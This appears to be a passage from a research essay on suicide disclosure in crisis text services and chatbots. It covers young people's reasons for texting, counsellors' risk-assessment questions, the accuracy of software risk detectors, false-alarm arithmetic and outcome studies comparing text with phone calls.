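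Writing also made it easier to leave a conversation. Taylor could send the word "stop" at any moment without the guilt of hanging up on someone. In college, she had used text lines to build up the confidence to tell her therapist she was suicidal, which is very close to what advocates of bridging hope a chatbot might do. Some participants turned to a stranger to spare the people they knew. Wyn said "it's a stranger or it's nothing," because Wyn worried that friends would tire of hearing about suicidal thoughts that were not going away.

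Not everyone shared these preferences. Ray felt more listened to when he heard a human voice, and others who had never texted a crisis line imagined that a call would be more personal. In a RAND survey of California adults, which Medical Xpress reported alongside the study of call centres, 62% said they would use a phone line to cope with suicidal thoughts, 46% favoured web chat and 43% favoured texting.

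LaForge's own interviews were a small test of whether people are franker in writing. Participants could choose how to talk to her, and 19 chose text messages, 12 the phone and eight Zoom. The spoken interviews were longer and more detailed, but the team judged people about equally forthright in all three. Participants had presumably picked the medium they found easiest, so the result is stronger evidence for offering a choice than for any advantage of text. The sample was also unusual, since it came from a single state and 85% of participants belonged to a sexual minority, a group that may have particular reasons to value a silent and anonymous service.

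### What people hold back

Writing gives people time to find the right words and to take words out. LaForge and colleagues found signs that young adults adjusted how much they disclosed in order to get the support they wanted without bringing in the police or an ambulance.

Throughout the interviews, participants worried about being forced to stay in hospital, their parents finding out, and police coming to the door. When 988 launched, Oliver's friends warned him that it would call the police straight away. He looked into it and learned that this was untrue, but the fear stayed at the back of his mind. Kim, who had used a text service, was nervous because she had seen people online say they ended up in hospital after contacting a hotline. Renee, who had never texted one, feared the conversation would go on some sort of record, and Jamie feared a future employer might discover it. Crisis services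 rarely send anyone, but these young people were relying on stories they had heard.

Transcripts are hard to interpret because a texter who denies having a plan may be telling the truth or may be trying to stop the counsellor from sending anyone. A counsellor might notice a hesitation in speech, but in writing it looks like any other gap between messages.

Counsellors' replies could also discourage people. Participants disliked replies that seemed scripted, and some felt that the counsellor moved on to resources before understanding what was wrong. Ray asked one service not to send breathing exercises because they didn't help him, but it sent them anyway.

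To ease the fear of consequences, Kids Help Phone has taken the unusual step of removing its own ability to trace phone calls or internet addresses. Haner explains that its counsellors tell young people at the start about their duty to report certain dangers, and caution them not to give identifying details unless they want a report made, which leaves the decision to the young person. In 2012, 43% of callers said they had not spoken to anyone else about their problem. It is unknown whether the guarantee of anonymity led to more disclosures. Its obvious drawback is that the service cannot find someone who is in danger and won't say where they are.

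### How young people word suicidal thoughts

Van Wyk and Gibson (2022), in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, studied 125 text conversations, containing 5,933 messages, from Youthline, a New Zealand helpline for people aged 12 to 24. The texters were suicidal when they wrote, so the study does not depend on what they remembered later.

Many people wrote about suicidal thoughts as something ordinary. "Thoughts are becoming part of an everyday thing now," one texted. Another referred to "the whole suicide thing", and some used abbreviations that an older reader might not recognise. Several described the thoughts as an outside force that was loud, won every argument, or had died down to murmurs. A system that relies on dramatic language to recognise a crisis could easily miss messages like these.

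Most were also ambivalent. One wrote of wanting to leave this world but not to die, and many said that what they really wanted was for the pain to end. When counsellors asked about intent, they often answered "maybe", "probably", "not yet" or "I don't know". One texter denied being suicidal and explained that "passively wanting to die and being actively suicidal are different things." Van Wyk and Gibson see this ambivalence as an opportunity for counsellors to side with the part of the person that wants to live.

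Texters' answers to direct questions sometimes suggested less immediate danger than their first messages had, and sometimes more. Two texters began by saying they wanted to die, but both said no when the counsellor asked about a plan or about that night. One was sick of hurting, and the other had no one to talk to. About half of all the texters had thought about how they might end their lives, and a few were in immediate danger while they wrote. Some refused to give details, including one who confirmed having a plan and then told the counsellor, "You don't need to know." Most of those in immediate danger did not want emergency services, but one texter who at first would not give an address later shared contact details, and Youthline connected them with further help.

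The texters often asked only for someone who would listen and try to understand without judging them or playing down the problem. Many did not want anyone to tell them what to do.

The transcripts give a better picture of open disclosure than of hints because of how they were selected. A Youthline employee searched the database for the word "suicide" and pulled the 200 most recent conversations. Van Wyk and Gibson then kept only those in which the texter explicitly mentioned wanting to die or end their life. They dropped ten because it was unclear whether the texter was suicidal and the counsellor had not asked. The search missed conversations in which neither person typed the word. Ines said that everyone would be better off without her, and such a search would have found her conversation only because Mark used the word in his question.

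### What people tell chatbots

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November she had begun to talk about depression. But neither they nor her best friend knew how severe her distress was, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found long conversations with ChatGPT on Sophie's laptop. She had been using it as a therapist named Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations, shared by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley.

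ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Reiley's daughter, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, and she now campaigns for the industry to change.

The log shows that someone can confide in a machine what she is keeping from her current therapist. It can't show what she would have done without the machine. She might have told her friend, as her mother thinks, or she might have told nobody, as some of LaForge's participants said they would have done.

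Surveys show that many other people have turned to chatbots, as she did, but these surveys measure use, not disclosure. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, and a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which as many as one in five teenagers and young adults did so. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% does measure disclosure, but as a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom use it for other things. Comparing it with the Lifeline's 84% therefore can't show that people hide suicidal thoughts from chatbots. That would require knowing what share of suicidal users mention those thoughts to a chatbot.

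Ajmani's respondents gave reasons for confiding in a chatbot that resemble the reasons for texting a crisis line. But a texter knows that a human will read the message and might send help, even if the texter doesn't want it, while a chatbot user may assume that nobody will intervene. If fear of the police leads texters to leave things out of their messages to 988, people may tell a chatbot those things. They may also start leaving them out of their chats once they learn that a company can alert somebody, so an alert system could prevent some of the disclosures it was built to catch.

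### How a chatbot could ask

The Lifeline and Youthline transcripts both suggest that a chatbot should ask about suicide in plain words when someone hints at it. A chatbot that asks only after the user writes "suicide" would miss people like Ines. A form at the start would miss them too, since most users of a general-purpose chatbot have not come for help, and those who have may not tick the box.

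A general-purpose chatbot can't truthfully say that it asks everyone, as Mark did. It could instead quote what the person wrote: "You said everyone would be better off without you. Are you having thoughts of suicide?" Quoting the remark also shows that the chatbot has taken in this particular message, which LaForge's participants felt was lacking in replies that seemed scripted.

People asked about suicide may not give a clear yes or no. One Youthline counsellor asked a texter whether death seemed the better option or whether they wanted the pain to stop, and the texter replied that it was both. A chatbot should accept answers like that, and "I don't know", before it asks about plans and moves through the further steps of the risk ladder. It should also be ready to ask again later, because Youthline's texters described thoughts that grew and faded within hours, and someone who says no early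 in the evening may answer differently by midnight.

People are also entitled to know what will happen as a result of their answer. LaForge and colleagues suggest that crisis services explain their rules on emergency intervention more openly, and a chatbot could do the same in one truthful sentence. If no human will see the conversation, the chatbot should not imply that someone is watching. If the company may alert someone, the user should be able to find that out before disclosing. Some people will say less if they know the rule, but a person who learns of it only afterwards may never confide in anyone again.

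Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take an instant list of phone numbers as a sign that the listener wants to get rid of them. In most cases a chatbot can respond to the disclosure first and give the helpline number a sentence or two later. If the person is in immediate danger, it has to give the number at once.

988 could find out fairly cheaply how much writing itself contributes. While callers wait, it could ask them one question about suicidal thoughts, worded as in the pre-chat survey, and have them answer on the keypad. If callers said yes nearly as often as chatters, the gap would come mainly from what people are willing to say aloud and what counsellors ask. If the share of callers saying yes stayed near 23%, people with suicidal thoughts must be choosing chat.

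A trial could then test the medium directly by randomly assigning people who were happy with either medium to a call or a chat. The service would ask them the keypad or survey question before assigning them, and counsellors would later ask everyone the same question about suicide at the same point in the conversation. If writing makes disclosure easier, a larger share of the people who had already reported suicidal thoughts would tell the counsellor about them in the chat group than in the phone group. People in Alex's position couldn't take part, because a phone call might put them in danger, so the trial would probably understate how much writing helps the people who need it most. A third group could knowingly type their answers to software, with a trained human standing by, which would show whether people disclose more to software than to a counsellor.

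## Assessing suicide risk from written messages

When Ines said that she sometimes had thoughts of suicide, Mark had to judge from a few lines of text how much danger she was in that night. Crisis services make this judgment by asking a short series of questions, and researchers have trained software to make it from the transcript alone. Both methods are better at recognising that someone is suicidal than at predicting who will attempt suicide.

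### The risk ladder

Crisis Text Line's counsellors place each texter on a four-step ladder: thoughts of suicide, a plan, access to the means, and an intention to act within 24 hours. Gould and colleagues analysed the highest step each texter reached, so someone who had calmed down by the end of the conversation still counted as having been in danger.

The steps form what psychologists call a Guttman scale, in which a yes to any item implies a yes to all the items before it. Four yes-or-no questions can produce 16 patterns of answers, but a Guttman scale allows only five, so a single number gives the whole pattern. Ines is on step one, which means she has thoughts of suicide but no plan, means or set time. A supervisor watching twenty conversations who sees a texter on step three knows at once that this person has thoughts, a plan and the means but has not set a time.

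Researchers sometimes discover a Guttman scale by asking everyone every question and finding that hardly anybody breaks the order. The risk ladder imposes its order, because a texter can't reach the step for means without first confirming a plan. But someone without a plan may have the means at home and act on impulse. Mark stopped asking the risk questions when Ines said she had no plan, so he never learned what she had within reach. An untrue answer at the first step does even more damage, since a counsellor has little reason to ask about plans once a texter has denied having any suicidal thoughts.

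Researchers describe even the top step of the ladder differently. In *Text Psychometrics*, a study of Crisis Text Line conversations from 2017 to 2022, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) give its time frame as 48 hours, whereas Gould's team gives 24. A texter with a plan for the following night could therefore be on the top step under the 48-hour definition but one step lower under the 24-hour definition.

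### The questions US counsellors must ask

The national guidelines set a minimum that every centre in the Lifeline network must meet. Under the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Risk Assessment Standards* (2007), the minimum was to ask three questions, about current suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts in the past two months, and any past suicide attempt. A yes to any of them called for a full risk assessment.

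Under the current rules, in 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) sets out the two current opening questions. The first is whether the person has had any thoughts of suicide "in the past few days, including today". The second is "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors may use their own words if they get the same information. In chat and text, they should ask within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages.

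The opening questions now cover harm done today instead of past attempts, which have moved to the fuller assessment. The counsellor first needs to find out whether an attempt is already under way, because patiently discussing another problem, such as exam results, would then be a serious mistake. Asking about the "past few days" also helps because a person who isn't ready to talk about tonight may admit to having had suicidal thoughts a few days earlier, and the conversation can continue from there.

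If the answer to the first question is yes, the counsellor explores four areas: desire to die, intent, capability, and buffers, which are whatever helps keep the person alive. Ines's love for her sister is a buffer. The risk ladder does not account for it, so she would be on step one even without it.

988 counsellors use their judgement, not a score, to decide whether a risk is imminent. They consider it imminent when they believe the person is likely to act in the very near future unless somebody intervenes. This may be the case when someone has the desire, intent and capability to die. Centres must have a supervisor available at all hours for counsellors to consult about these cases.

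Mark followed these rules fairly well. He asked Ines about suicide in the fourth message of their conversation, but he never asked whether she had already hurt herself that day.

A question can sound as if the counsellor is asking it only because it is required. Phoebe, a young adult interviewed by LaForge and colleagues, had talked to enough counsellors to know the script, and she could tell when they were "going through the motions of we need to ask this". People who know the script may also know which answers will lead a counsellor to involve a supervisor.

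### Judging risk without a voice

Text messages lack the sounds a counsellor can hear on the phone, such as crying, slurred speech or a person walking along a busy road. Software can also use sound to assess risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes two earlier studies, on an Australian telehealth service and a Chinese hotline, that sorted calls into low and high risk by their sound instead of their words.

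Silence is harder to interpret, because a texter who writes nothing for six minutes may be making tea, crying, talking to someone who has just walked in, or in danger. A counsellor who is handling another chat may also notice the gap late. When a message does arrive, the texter may have rewritten it to remove anything that seemed likely to bring the police.

Text has some advantages for assessment. Mark can reread exactly what Ines wrote before he decides what it means, and a supervisor can read the same words without relying on his summary. He can also ask about a silence he can't interpret: "You went quiet for a bit. Are you safe right now?" Because counsellors can observe less in writing, they have to ask more questions, so it matters a great deal whether asking is safe.

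### Whether asking raises suicidal thoughts

Asking about suicide did not appear to induce suicidal thoughts in the meta-analyses and reviews cited in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*. Many people fear that asking could plant the idea or strengthen it, and in a 2015 survey of research ethics committee members, 65% were concerned that studies of suicide might increase participants' risk. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, an earlier review, from 2019, that cites the survey, reports that talking about suicide with patients often reduces both distress and suicidal thoughts. In one study it covers, 17 of 20 people with bipolar disorder who had taken part in research that discussed suicide said they had not found the subject distressing.

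Even if the average effect of asking about suicide is reassuring, asking may still harm some people. One commentator, whom the 2019 review criticises, wanted ethics committees to consider that a single participant might attempt suicide after being questioned. But a person whom nobody asks may also make an attempt that a question could have prevented. The average is a reasonable guide because nobody can identify the exceptions in advance.

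*The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, a 2014 study, followed a large group of internet users over time. People who had disclosed suicidal thoughts online later had more of them. People who had consulted anonymous strangers about their mental health showed no such rise, though their depression and anxiety increased. The researchers interpret these changes as effects of what people did online, but people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to go online and say so. Posting a disclosure is also very different from answering a trained person who asks and then stays to listen.

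Asking about suicide may be safe partly because the person asking stays to listen. Most of the evidence that it is safe comes from clinicians and researchers, who don't usually ask and then end the conversation. A chatbot might, and the model that Judd and colleagues tested became less likely to invite further talk as people disclosed more. The evidence supports asking as part of a continuing conversation much more than asking and then giving only a phone number.

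### Software trained on counsellors' judgments

Software could spare people from being asked about suicide, or at least give a busy counsellor a second opinion. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, tested this on 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text app that served people in Utah, Idaho and Nevada. SafeUT's counsellors, who are clinical social workers, rate each whole conversation as low, moderate or high risk, or as needing an emergency referral. The researchers combined the ratings above low into a "higher risk" group, which made up 14.7% of conversations, and trained a language model to predict which group the counsellor had chosen. The model was a small forerunner of those behind today's chatbots.

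When tested on conversations it had not seen, the model flagged 62% of those the counsellors had rated higher risk (its sensitivity) and did not flag 93% of those they had rated lower risk (its specificity). Its precision was 60%, so two in five of the conversations it flagged were ones the counsellors had rated lower risk. A simpler model that used only the frequency of words and word pairs raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 76%, but it flagged only 40% of the higher-risk conversations.

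Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations in which the language model's risk rating differed from the counsellor's. The model had rated 32 of these lower than the counsellor had, and the reviewers agreed with the model's rating in 15 of them. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the other 33, but the reviewers agreed with the model's rating in at least 13. So at least 28 of the model's 65 apparent errors may have been the counsellor's. Counsellors handle several chats at once and can overlook a remark or forget to record it. They also know things that are not in the transcript, such as what the same person said last month. In 25 of the 65 conversations the client had stopped replying, so nobody could be sure of the risk.

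The reviewers read only the cases where the model and the counsellor disagreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that both made. The model also had the advantage of reading both sides of the conversation, and a counsellor's follow-up question about a plan is a strong clue that something is wrong. Software that reads only what a user types to a chatbot lacks this clue unless the chatbot also asks good questions.

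Low and colleagues tried to predict a more serious outcome, whether Crisis Text Line staff would request emergency services for a texter. Their model scored each conversation on 49 known risk factors and simple measures such as who wrote more. It predicted this outcome nearly as well from the first three-quarters of a conversation as from all of it, which might let a service alert a supervisor sooner. The strongest predictors were mentions of means of suicide, mentions of substance use, and the texter writing more than the counsellor. Mentions of the police came next, although these may occur because a dispatch is already under discussion.

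The model's performance is hard to judge because the paper's figures imply two different base rates. The test set contained 206 conversations that ended in a dispatch and 2,152 in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, so dispatches made up 9%, but the paper's chart shows a base rate of 22%. Guessing would produce a main score equal to the base rate. The model scored about 0.62, which is roughly seven times the score expected from guessing if the base rate is 9%, and under three times if it is 22%. The test was also easier than a supervisor's job because it left out texters who had a plan and the means but whom a counsellor calmed, and the decision is difficult in those cases.

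### Following risk from one message to the next

Most research on detecting suicide risk uses social media posts or clinical notes, which are complete before the software analyses them. Large language models do well on such material. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), they can identify suicidal thoughts and plans and assess risk, and they improve with a few worked examples or further training. A chatbot has the harder task of detecting danger during the conversation.

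*Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called CRADLE-Dialogue. The same group's earlier benchmark, *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), had clinicians label single posts. For CRADLE-Dialogue, the researchers had GPT-5 turn Reddit posts into 600 conversations of about 15 messages each, with the crisis becoming clear early, midway or late. Four mental health professionals then labelled the messages, marking an "alert" at the first ambiguous sign of a crisis and a "confirm" where its type became explicit. Ines's remark that everyone would be better off without her would be an alert, and her answer to Mark's question would be a confirm.

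The models had to label each of the user's messages using only the conversation up to that point. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got an F1 score of 57 out of 100. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the labels and adds few false ones. Claude found 63% of the clinicians' labels, which, combined with its F1 score, implies that about half of the labels it gave were correct. When it only had to identify which crises occurred anywhere in the conversation, its F1 rose to 70.

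The models had the most trouble with early signs. Of 237 alerts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b missed 127 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash missed 99. Every model in the paper's sample of errors missed "I'm officially 100 days clean today", which the clinicians had marked as an alert for a past crisis. Other models applied too many labels. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave 1,609 false ones, nearly three per conversation.

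These scores somewhat understate the models' performance, because a correct label placed one message late counts as a mistake. The clinicians agreed only moderately to fairly well before they settled their differences, so no model could be expected to reach 100. Only 151 of the 713 labels concern suicidal thoughts, and the rest cover alerts, self-harm, abuse and sexual violence. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Byun's team also raised the F1 of an open model from 44 to 51 by training it on similar conversations, which suggests that the weakness is partly due to a lack of training on such conversations.

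More importantly, the conversations are invented. They show people talking to friends, therapists, teachers and doctors or posting online, but never talking to a crisis text service or a chatbot. The models also couldn't take part in the conversations, whereas Mark could ask Ines what her ambiguous remark meant instead of having to decide for himself.

### Agreeing with a rating and predicting an attempt

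Counsellors assigned SafeUT's labels, the Crisis Text Line labels came from a staff decision, and clinicians who read fictional dialogues labelled CRADLE-Dialogue. In the Arabic helpline study, trained operators rated risk during the calls. None of these labels records what anyone did afterwards. A model that matched SafeUT's counsellors perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and nobody would know how many of the people it rated higher risk went on to attempt suicide.

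Even studies that follow people over time have predicted suicide poorly. In 2017 a team led by the psychologist Joseph Franklin pooled 365 studies from fifty years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Since 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, has told clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It recommends that assessments focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

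Rationing help by risk score works badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scale puts 1,000 people in a high-risk group, of whom 2% attempt suicide, and 50,000 in a low-risk group, of whom 0.2% do. The scale separates the two groups well, with a tenfold difference in risk, but 20 of the attempts come from the high-risk group and 100 from the low-risk group. A service that helped only the high-risk group would therefore miss five attempts in six.

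Crisis Text Line also ranks people by apparent risk, but it uses the ranking to decide whom to answer first. Everyone in the queue still gets a counsellor, so a texter ranked too low usually waits a few minutes longer. The same error would be far more serious if people with low scores got no answer.

### The same detector in two settings

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common the problem is. A hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be much better than Broadbent's. Its alarms would be right far more often at a crisis text service where 23% of people are suicidal, the share that Crisis Text Line's counsellors recorded, than on a general chatbot where 0.15% are, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate.

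| Per 100,000 people | Crisis text service | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | 23,000 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged | 20,700 | 135 |
| Missed | 2,300 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged | 770 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 96% | 12% |

The detector performs equally well in both places. It wrongly flags about one in a hundred people who aren't suicidal, but the chatbot has so many of these users that false alarms far outnumber true ones. Among 800 million weekly users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about eight million. For half of its alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to rise to nearly 99.9%. With the sensitivity and specificity that Broadbent's team measured, only about one alarm in 75 would be correct.

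Crisis Text Line's percentage counts any suicidal thoughts a counsellor noted, while OpenAI's counts explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Some of the people wrongly flagged on the chatbot would therefore have milder or unspoken suicidal thoughts and might welcome the attention. But even if the true share were ten times higher, at 1.5%, about two flags in five would still be false.

### Inferring silently or asking openly

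A company could act on such an alarm without telling the user, by adding a helpline number, ending the conversation, alerting a human reviewer or contacting someone. The chatbot could instead ask the user about suicidal thoughts.

Asking works as a second test. In the same illustration, suppose the chatbot asks all 1,135 or so people flagged in every 100,000 whether they are having thoughts of suicide. If nine in ten of the suicidal users say yes, and one in a hundred of the others says yes by mistake, about 92% of the yes answers are correct. Nine in ten is probably optimistic, because some texters are careful about what they reveal. If only half say yes, 87% of the yes answers are still correct, but the chatbot misses half of the suicidal users the detector flagged, which is another reason for it to ask again later.

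*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* provides some direct evidence that asking about suicide adds information. The study used language models to estimate from people's written answers how much support they needed, and compared the estimates with psychotherapists' assessments. A version with few questions was accurate overall but tended to miss suicidality. Adding an explicit question about suicide significantly improved it. The gain is probably inflated, because the therapists rated each person's need for support immediately after considering self-harm and suicidality. It is still plausible that the question adds information, since people often don't mention suicidal thoughts until somebody asks.

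Asking also does less harm when the system is wrong. An unnecessary question may puzzle or annoy a user who was joking about an exam, and a chatbot that asked constantly would soon sound as scripted as Phoebe's counsellors, but the user can correct the mistake in one word. If the system ends the conversation or sends the transcript to a stranger without telling the user, they may not know what happened or how to object. *Text Psychometrics* raises the broader danger that such software could assess people without their consent and that the results could count against them when they apply for jobs or insurance.

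Missing someone at risk is worse than either kind of false alarm. An assessor who infers risk from messages without asking misses people whose words look ordinary, and those people never get the chance to correct the mistake. Asking also fails with people who don't want to tell, some of whom would reveal more to someone who observed without asking. The strongest reason not to rely on the answer alone is that a person in immediate danger may say "I'm fine".

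A chatbot can't ask every user about suicide, as 988 does, so it has to infer from users' messages when to ask. The threshold for flagging someone should depend on what the chatbot does next. In the illustration, the detector flags about seven people who aren't suicidal for every one who is. Reaching that one person seems to justify asking the other seven an unnecessary question, but not sending the police to them. A weak hint is therefore enough to justify a question, but anything that takes a decision away from the user needs much stronger evidence, preferably including what the user says when asked.

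A bridging chatbot can use a crude detector of suicide risk, because helping someone who isn't suicidal to talk to a sister does no harm. A counselling chatbot needs a much better detector, because it has to recognise when talking is no longer enough. Neither Broadbent's results nor Byun's show that software can do this reliably.

Researchers could test asking directly about suicide in a trial with consenting adults who use a chatbot. When a user gives a hint like Ines's, the chatbot would at random either ask about suicide or reply just as warmly without asking. Trained people would stand by in both groups. The researchers would measure suicidal thoughts that evening and a week later, and find out who had talked to another person. If the group that was asked did no worse and more of them found help, the case for asking would be strong. If suicidal thoughts increased in that group, the evidence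 from clinics would not apply to chatbots.

Testing how well software predicts suicide attempts would require following people after the conversation. A crisis text service could ask texters for permission to contact them a month later and to check hospital records. If 1% attempted suicide in that month, 10,000 participants would yield about 100 attempts, enough to roughly compare how well the software's score, the counsellor's rating and the texter's own answers predicted them. If the software clearly predicted attempts better than the other two, silent monitoring would be easier to defend, at least as a way of alerting a human. If the texters' own answers predicted attempts just as well, a chatbot would have little reason to infer risk secretly instead of asking about it.

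## Whether text conversations help, and how they compare with calls

A chatbot has little reason to copy crisis counsellors if people feel no better after texting them. In surveys, most texters who respond say the conversation helped, and many feel better by the end of it. But hardly any studies have a comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the conversation. Research on telephone crisis lines goes back further and covers more countries, but it also rarely includes comparison groups.

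### What texters report at the end

Gould and colleagues studied 85,877 Crisis Text Line users, of whom 86.5% found the conversation helpful. Fewer felt less overwhelmed (39.5%), more hopeful (37.8%) or less depressed (27.6%), and about 6% felt worse on each of these questions. Among the 19,718 texters whose counsellors had noted suicidal thoughts, 46.1% felt less suicidal afterwards, 25.3% felt the same and 5.1% felt more suicidal.

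Nearly a quarter of the suicidal texters skipped that last question, and the percentages include them in the total. Of those who answered it, 60% felt less suicidal, 33% the same and 7% more. Applying the 46.1% figure to all suicidal texters means assuming that nobody who skipped the question improved, while applying the 60% figure means assuming that they improved as often as those who answered. Crisis Text Line helped to fund the study and employed one of its authors.

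People can find a conversation helpful without feeling much better. Ines might say a conversation helped because she now knows what to write to her tutor, even if she is as sad as before. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a service relieves distress. This also applies to chatbots, including those that satisfied 79% of Ajmani's respondents.

Madelyn Gould had already led a similar study of the Lifeline's chat service, published in 2021. Her team matched 13,130 surveys completed after a chat with the forms the same people had filled in beforehand. People rated their distress both times, so they did not have to remember how they had felt at the start. Distress was substantially lower afterwards. Two-thirds of chatters found the chat helpful, and 45% of the suicidal chatters felt less suicidal. About 30% reported no change and about 12% got worse. Two-thirds of the 39,911 forms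 filled in before a chat had no matching survey.

### Evidence from the Netherlands and Canada

Other studies are smaller, but some do not rely on texters to fill in a survey. In 2017 Jan Mokkenstorm and his co-authors published an analysis of 526 chat logs from the Dutch service 113Online, using measures developed by other researchers for telephone calls. In their September 2026 review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues summarise its results as positive overall and comparable to those of telephone hotlines. Mokkenstorm's team also thought that the counsellors should focus more on suicide. Using logs avoids the bias that arises when only some people answer a survey, but raters can judge only the feelings that people put into words.

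The same review covers two studies by Côté and Mishara of Canada's national suicide prevention text line. In the first, of 112 text exchanges, distress fell between the beginning and the end of the exchange. In the second, of 146 texters, 78% were less upset afterwards and 54% felt more able to cope.

Côté also studied a Quebec service with Lane. Their paper, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* (2024), reports the views of both users and counsellors. Of 259 suicidal users who answered a survey, 82.6% said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed, and 76.8% said they felt more in control of their suicidal thoughts. Counsellors rated 4,573 of their own conversations and thought the person felt better in only 56% of them.

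Counsellors were unsure whether the person felt better in 34% of conversations and thought the person felt no better in just 10%. When they had an opinion, they thought the person felt better 85% of the time, close to the users' own rate. A survey answered mainly by people who stayed to the end would provide little information about the conversations where counsellors were unsure.

### Comparing the results with those of calls

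The results of the best recent telephone study at first look much better than those for text conversations. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 crisis centres in 2020 or 2021. Of these, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

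| | Crisis Text Line | Lifeline chat | Lifeline calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 85,877 | 13,130 | 437 |
| Share with suicidal thoughts | 23% | 84% | All |
| When researchers asked | Right after | Right after | 13 days later, on average |
| Found it helpful | 86.5% | 66.8% | 97.7% |
| Felt less suicidal (suicidal people only) | 46.1% | 45% | Not asked |

The callers were selected in several stages. At the end of a call, counsellors chose whether to ask the caller for permission to pass on their details, and left out anyone who needed emergency services. They asked 1,169 callers, and 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 of these at random, found 22 ineligible and interviewed 437 of the remaining 620. A caller who was angry or had hung up was unlikely to be interviewed. The callers also answered a live interviewer, which may have encouraged politeness, and each received $50.

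Callers would have found it especially hard to say whether the call had stopped them, since nobody knows what they would have done without it. About a quarter of them, 111 people, said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts when they rang. Yet only 44 callers answered that the question didn't apply because they had not been at risk, seven said the call had not stopped them at all, and three gave no answer. Even if all 54 were among the 111, at least 57 callers credited the call with preventing something they had described as not at all likely. Perhaps they were expressing gratitude, or had felt less sure of themselves at the time than they later remembered.

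The two text samples also differ greatly in how many people had suicidal thoughts. Gould and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why fewer chatters than texters found the conversation helpful, since suicidal texters had somewhat worse outcomes than other texters.

It probably explains only a small part of the difference. According to the same paper, nearly 90% of suicidal Crisis Text Line users found the conversation helpful, so a gap of about 20 percentage points remains among suicidal people. The rest could come from differences in age, initial distress, counsellors, or who answered the survey. When both studies asked suicidal people whether they felt less suicidal, the results were almost identical, at 46.1% and 45%. This is the fairest comparison between the two services, and it suggests they do about equally well.

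### Independent ratings of calls

Telephone researchers have also used silent monitors, who listen to calls without taking part and rate the caller's state. Their findings are less favourable than the callers' own reports. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study of 1,431 American crisis calls from 2003 and 2004 in which callers improved on average, but many individual measures did not change significantly. In one of Mishara's telephone studies, suicidal urgency fell during the call for 16% of callers, stayed the same for 76% and rose for 8%.

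Young callers did better in an Australian study covered by the same review. Two raters listened to 100 taped calls to Kids Helpline and found a significant fall in suicidal thoughts, although 14% of the callers were still suicidal at the end.

Mokkenstorm's team compared 113Online's chats with American calls from the same period as the 1,431 calls. Given the ratings above, "comparable to calls" means comparable to a modest average improvement, not that 97.7% of Dutch chatters felt helped. The American calls were also about a decade older than the Dutch chats.

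In a systematic review of 30 studies, *Text-based Psychological Crisis Intervention*, Costa (2024) found no notable difference between text and phone but warned that few studies had compared the two. Children in the early Dutch research described above preferred chat. So there is no good evidence that people do worse in writing, and losing the counsellor's voice doesn't seem to be a serious handicap. This weakens the objection that a chatbot can't help because it can't hear the user, but not the objection that the user isn't talking to a person.

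### Differences in pace, length and waiting

Written conversations take much longer than calls. In one month at 988's specialised LGBTQI+ service, calls averaged about 12 minutes, while the two written channels averaged about 31 and 50 minutes, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, a page of official US figures.

People may still say less in that time. Crisis Text Line's conversations contain about thirty messages. If each message has 20 words, the exchange totals 600 words. Two people talking at 140 words a minute would say almost 1,700 in a 12-minute call. On these rough assumptions, a counsellor like Mark may have little to work with. In Côté and Mishara's first study, exchanges with more words tended to include fuller exploration of the problem and more planning, although a texter who already feels better may simply write more.

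The slow pace also has advantages. Jazz, one of the young adults LaForge interviewed, valued being able to adjust a message before sending it. A chatbot replies within seconds and can easily write 200 words at a time, so three of its replies could contain as many words as a whole crisis text conversation. Its users would keep the advantages of writing only if the replies were short enough to answer and didn't make them feel hurried.

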